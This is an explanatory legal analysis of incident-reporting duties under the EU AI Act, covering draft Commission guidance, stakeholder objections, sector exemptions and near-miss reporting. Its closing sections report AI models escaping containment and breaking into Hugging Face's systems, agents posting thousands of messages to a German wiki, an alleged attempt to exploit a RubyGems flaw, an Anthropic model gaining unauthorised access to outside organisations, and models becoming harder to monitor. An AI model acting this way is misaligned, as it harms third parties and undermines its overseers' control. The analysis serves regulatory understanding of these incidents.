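Without criteria, national authorities may also reach different answers. Karathanasis raised this doubt in 2024, noting that the Act gives no thresholds for severity and that authorities would assess it case by case. Karathanasis added that answers could also differ on critical infrastructure, because a separate EU directive lets Member States set their own thresholds for significant disruptions. The Commission has since reduced the problem by proposing a figure for property damage and a detailed list of harms to health. Its proposal for fundamental rights still leaves uncertainty, because each of the 27 Member States could interpret "large scale" differently.

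### The 24-hour limits and urgent repairs

The draft interprets a deployer's duty to inform the provider "immediately" as meaning within 24 hours. AFME objected that it is unclear why deployers have 24 hours when providers have 15 days to report.

The two limits apply to different tasks, since a deployer only has to pass on what it has identified, while a provider may first have to establish a causal link. The Act already requires deployers to act "immediately", so a 24-hour limit arguably gives them more time than that word alone would. A longer limit could cause problems when a report is due within two days. If those two days start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, a deployer that waits 24 hours leaves the provider only 24 more.

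Another 24-hour rule in the draft is harder to defend. If a deployer contacts the provider and gets no answer within 24 hours, it should consider the provider unreachable and take over the provider's obligations. A hospital that emails a small software firm on Friday evening could become responsible on Saturday evening for investigating a system whose code it has never seen. AFME asked for more guidance on when deployers must take over. An exception for weekends or a requirement to try a second means of contact would be reasonable.

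AFME also suggested that a deployer should not have to report if the provider has done so. Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform both the provider and the authority, so guidance cannot remove that duty. A separate notice from the deployer is also a useful check on a provider that decides not to report.

The draft requires providers to react to authorities "within reasonable time, but not later than 24 hours", while Article 73(6) requires cooperation without setting such a limit. AFME disagreed with the draft's examples of cooperation and supported "within a reasonable time" without further conditions. Its position is better if "reacting" means supplying everything an authority requests, since collecting logs and training records can take weeks. A 24-hour limit for acknowledging a request would be easier to justify.

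AFME had a related complaint about repairs, because the draft lists software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes among the changes that may require notice to the authorities. These are normal responses to an incident, and AFME wants the restriction to cover only changes that may "significantly" affect an investigation. It overstated the problem by calling such changes prohibited, since a provider may make them after informing the authorities. But the draft does go further than the Act, which restricts only investigations that alter the system. The draft covers "any change" that could impair the authorities' assessment, which may include urgent repairs that are not part of an investigation. A provider can satisfy both texts by sending a short notice and keeping a copy of the faulty version before installing the repair.

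### Unfilled gaps and duplicate reports

The draft's unfinished passages closely match the questionnaire, in which the Commission asked respondents for the missing material. It requested examples of environmental harm, factors for contacting certification bodies, and situations in which a deployer cannot reach the provider, among other things. Leaving these gaps was a reasonable way to consult in 2025, but they are harder to excuse now because the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

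The Commission also postponed its explanation of how Article 73 interacts with several other reporting laws. BSA asked it to avoid duplicate reports under AI and cybersecurity laws. AFME asked for a "report once" principle and fast-tracked guidance on the overlaps, and proposed that any future EU hub for incident reports accept those due under the AI Act. In its comments on simplifying EU digital rules, Insurance Europe, which represents insurers, similarly asked that authorities exchange data with each other instead of asking insurers for more reports.

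A single reporting channel is the strongest of these proposals because it would save work without hiding any incidents. AFME went further and asked to exempt rights infringements that data-protection law already covers. The Commission cannot grant this exemption through guidance, because Article 73(9) expressly keeps such infringements reportable.

AFME also found a drafting error. The draft refers to AI systems that "are considered financial entities", but an AI system, such as a credit-scoring program, is not a financial entity. AFME proposed referring instead to systems that financial entities deploy. It also asked for a secure way to attach logs and details of model and dataset versions to a report, which would help authorities reconstruct a malfunction.

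Fernández Ashman and colleagues identified a different omission in the draft, the lack of a structured route for reports from users, researchers, civil society or whistleblowers. The Act partly fills this gap. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, and Article 87 applies the EU's whistleblower protections to reports of infringements. But a malfunction can harm someone without infringing the Act. The final guidance could set out how authorities should handle outside reports of such harm, especially when the provider has reported nothing.

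## Which malfunctions fall outside the duty?

Providers will not have to report most malfunctions under Article 73. Many cause none of the harms the Act lists, and a smaller number cause a harm that another EU law already covers. General-purpose models come under a separate duty in Article 55. In 2026, two incidents at OpenAI raised doubts about how far that duty extends.

### Malfunctions that other laws cover

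If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73(10) limits the provider's reporting duty to infringements of fundamental-rights obligations. This probably excludes the harm in two of the European Commission's four examples of indirect causation. In one, an incorrect analysis of a medical image by software misleads a physician. Such software is normally a medical device, so the provider would report the patient's injury under medical-device law and not under Article 73. The same is probably true of the other example, in which a system wrongly rates a patient as low risk.

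Patients lose little protection, since medical-device law also covers near misses. But the AI Act's requirement to notify the Commission of every serious incident does not apply to these injuries, so the Commission will find it harder to see whether similar AI errors are occurring in medicine and elsewhere.

Article 73(9) contains a similar exemption for Annex III systems whose providers have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The Commission applies it to all critical-infrastructure systems in Annex III, including those for electricity, gas, water and road traffic, because two directives already require reports in those sectors. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive gives operators 24 hours to report incidents that significantly disrupt essential services or could do so. The NIS2 Directive, on cybersecurity, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification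 within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

The Commission's reading is too broad, because the directives mainly bind the companies that run the infrastructure, while the exemption in Article 73(9) depends on the duties of the AI system's *provider*. A grid operator that builds its own balancing software is also the provider, so the exemption fits. If the operator instead buys the software from a firm that neither directive covers, that firm has no equivalent duty. Under the wording of Article 73(9), the firm would have to report a malfunction that destroyed a transformer and caused a serious and irreversible disruption, but under the Commission's reading it would not have to.

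The draft also seems inconsistent. In an earlier passage, the Commission describes a provider that learns its system caused a disruption reported under NIS2, for example by an energy company. The Commission says the disruption should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible. That instruction would serve little purpose if providers in these sectors only had to report infringements of fundamental rights.

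The Commission gives two examples of infringements that would remain reportable. In one, a system that rations electricity uses a proxy for household income and repeatedly cuts off poorer areas. In the other, a system that ranks water pipes for replacement relies on a variable correlated with ethnicity, which delays access to safe water for some groups.

The Commission takes the same approach to credit scoring and insurance pricing, because the Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial companies to report major IT incidents. The exemption matters less in finance because discrimination, the most likely of the listed harms from a credit-scoring error, must still be reported.

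Article 2(2) goes further and exempts AI systems in products such as cars, aircraft and marine equipment from Article 73 altogether, including for incidents involving fundamental rights, on the ground that the products' own safety laws are sufficient. If a driver-assistance system brakes for no reason and injures a passenger, the AI Act requires no report. Lifts and toys, by contrast, remain under Article 73, and their providers may have to report the same incident twice. The draft groups machinery with lifts and toys, but that is probably out of date, since the Omnibus calls for separate machinery rules.

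| High-risk system | Report death, injury or damage under Article 73? | Report rights infringements under Article 73? |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software that is a medical device | No | Yes |
| Software controlling a power or water network | No, on the Commission's reading | Yes |
| A bank's own credit-scoring system | No, on the Commission's reading | Yes |
| Driver assistance in a car | No | No |
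| Safety component of a lift | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency-call classifier that no other reporting law covers | Yes | Yes |

### Malfunctions without a listed harm

If all the callers whom the faulty emergency-call classifier misses recover without serious harm, three other provisions still apply.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. This is how the company should discover that the classifier's sensitivity has fallen to 88%. The data stays with the company unless an authority asks for it.

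Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A classifier that misses more than twice as many life-threatening calls as its documentation states probably fails the Act's accuracy requirements. If the provider also learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must investigate and inform the market surveillance authority. The Act takes its definition of risk from the EU's market surveillance regulation, under which a product presents a risk if its potential harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose.

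The deployer has a parallel duty. Under Article 26(5), if the dispatch centre has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present such a risk, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. Suspending it could be a difficult decision, because a classifier with 88% sensitivity may still be better than none.

Under Articles 20 and 26, the authority can learn of a dangerous malfunction before it harms anyone, though both articles are among the postponed rules. Article 20 sets no deadline in days and depends on the provider's view of the risk, but the penalty for breaching it is clearer than for missing an Article 73 report. Article 16 expressly includes the Article 20 duties, so a provider that conceals a known risk falls within the EUR 15 million penalty tier.

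These provisions probably do not cover isolated near misses. If a nurse catches a single triage error in time, the provider can reasonably treat it as part of a documented error rate. The provider would at most record the error, and would not need to tell anyone outside the company.

#### Should providers have to report near misses?

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that near misses reveal a fault sooner. Suppose one in every 100 calls the classifier misses ends in a death that an earlier ambulance would have prevented. The system would then cause about one such death per 2,000 life-threatening calls before the update and one per 830 after it. Over 1,000 such calls, an authority could distinguish the change from chance if it knew about the 70 extra misses, but not if it heard only about deaths.

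*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues, about US state laws, that governments learn little they would not have heard anyway if companies only have to report mass casualties or enormous damage. This is less true of the AI Act, which covers a single death or serious injury. But the paper also argues that a law should not require companies to establish risks before they report, because reporting is supposed to produce information about those risks. This reasoning also applies to near misses in Europe.

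The main argument against requiring reports of near misses is their number. Even a classifier that performs exactly as documented could produce thousands a year, so the Business Software Alliance's warning about noise would be justified here. Providers would also have to judge what might have happened in each case, which is harder than establishing what did happen.

Mandatory reporting could discourage companies from looking for faults. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this problem for duties that arise only when a company assesses risk, since the company could avoid them by assessing less. They propose minimum requirements for the assessments and would let companies combine and anonymise their reports.

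Medical-device law shows that a duty to report near misses can work if it is limited to those that could have caused serious harm. For AI systems that make thousands of decisions a day, a sensible compromise would require periodic totals for known types of error, and individual reports for new types and for error rates well above the documented figure. The EU would have to amend the Act to do this, because guidance cannot extend the phrase "leads to" to cover harm that never happened.

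### General-purpose models and Article 55

Article 73 applies to AI systems, such as a recruitment tool, and not to the models inside them. Article 55(1)(c) covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Providers of other general-purpose models have no such duty.

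The reporting duties in Articles 73 and 55 can overlap. If a faulty model makes a high-risk recruitment tool discriminate, the tool's provider may have to report under Article 73 and the model's provider under Article 55. In other cases, only Article 55 is relevant. For example, if a general chatbot contributed to a user's death, Article 73 would usually not apply because the chatbot would not be a high-risk system.

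Article 55 does not define a serious incident, and the definition in Article 3(49) fits models poorly. That definition refers only to AI systems, as the European Commission acknowledges in the draft guidance. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so it is often unclear whether it has malfunctioned. The four listed harms also leave out some of the events that worry regulators most. For example, the theft of a powerful model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) might not immediately cause any of them.

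A voluntary code of practice fills part of this gap. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets these time limits for an initial report:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
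| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, accept it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

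The five-day limit has no equivalent in Article 73, and its legal basis could be disputed. The code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a company could argue that a cybersecurity breach without a listed harm is not a serious incident. But the code lists breaches separately from the four harms, which suggests that a breach need not cause one of them.

The code defines near misses as situations in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Companies do not have to report a near miss on its own, but they must include relevant data on near misses when they report a serious incident.

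#### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased one. The OECD's incident monitor classed the event as a malfunction that led directly to harm, although nobody stole customer data (*OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly and notified the AI Office.

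Two articles reach different conclusions about whether the breach had to be reported, but they are compatible because they deal with different laws. Arnold and Llerena concluded that reporting was arguably not mandatory under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Three of the four types of incident in those laws require actual harm on a scale that this breach did not reach. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

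In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Küsters reads Article 55 as applying only to models already on the market. Companies run their most demanding tests before release, so on this reading the exemption covers the period when an escape may be most likely.

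Küsters's argument is strong for a model that nobody outside the company can use. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe. Its provider therefore had a duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, but a model can also lead to an incident indirectly. If GPT-5.6 Sol made a real contribution, the breach was reportable as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, which OpenAI had signed. Otherwise, Küsters is probably right.

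There are several arguments for a narrower exemption, none of them conclusive:

- **Recital 115:** The recital, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* reproduces, refers to serious incidents that "the development or use" of a model causes. But recitals cannot override an article, and "development" could mean further work on a model that is already on sale.
- **Real-world testing:** Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial to gather data, which hardly describes an escape that the company was trying to prevent.
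- **Internal use:** The Commission told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Recital 97 gives this some support, because it exempts purely internal use only if, among other things, people's rights are unaffected.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He said the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover such escapes. An amendment would be the safest solution, since a duty to report an attack on another company should not depend on whether the attacking model was already on sale.

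#### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) began writing to a dormant German wiki for programmers. They left about 18,000 messages, many of them to each other. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment, meaning the agents had acted in ways the company did not intend.

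A Commission spokesperson said on 7 September that OpenAI had submitted an incident report (The Brussels Times, *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, 2026). The spokesperson would not say when (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*), so it is unclear whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* later stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, but the spokesperson's confirmation is stronger evidence.

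On the known facts, OpenAI probably did not have to file the report. Nobody has shown measurable harm, and anyone could edit the wiki, so writing to it was not an obvious cybersecurity breach. The incident therefore falls under none of the code's four time limits. OpenAI may have known of consequences it has not made public, or may have reported as a precaution.

OpenAI did not file a report in a third case. Independent researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the alleged attempt. Euractiv suggested that the company was interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. If the researchers are right but the attempt failed, the incident was a near miss, and the code did not require a separate report.

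#### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a similar incident in the summer, when a model under test gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October.

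According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents is particularly relevant to reporting, because the AI Office otherwise depends on companies to notice incidents and decide which ones are serious.

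*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The investigations may not depend on the reporting duty, since Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The research exemption could be an obstacle to that argument too. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.
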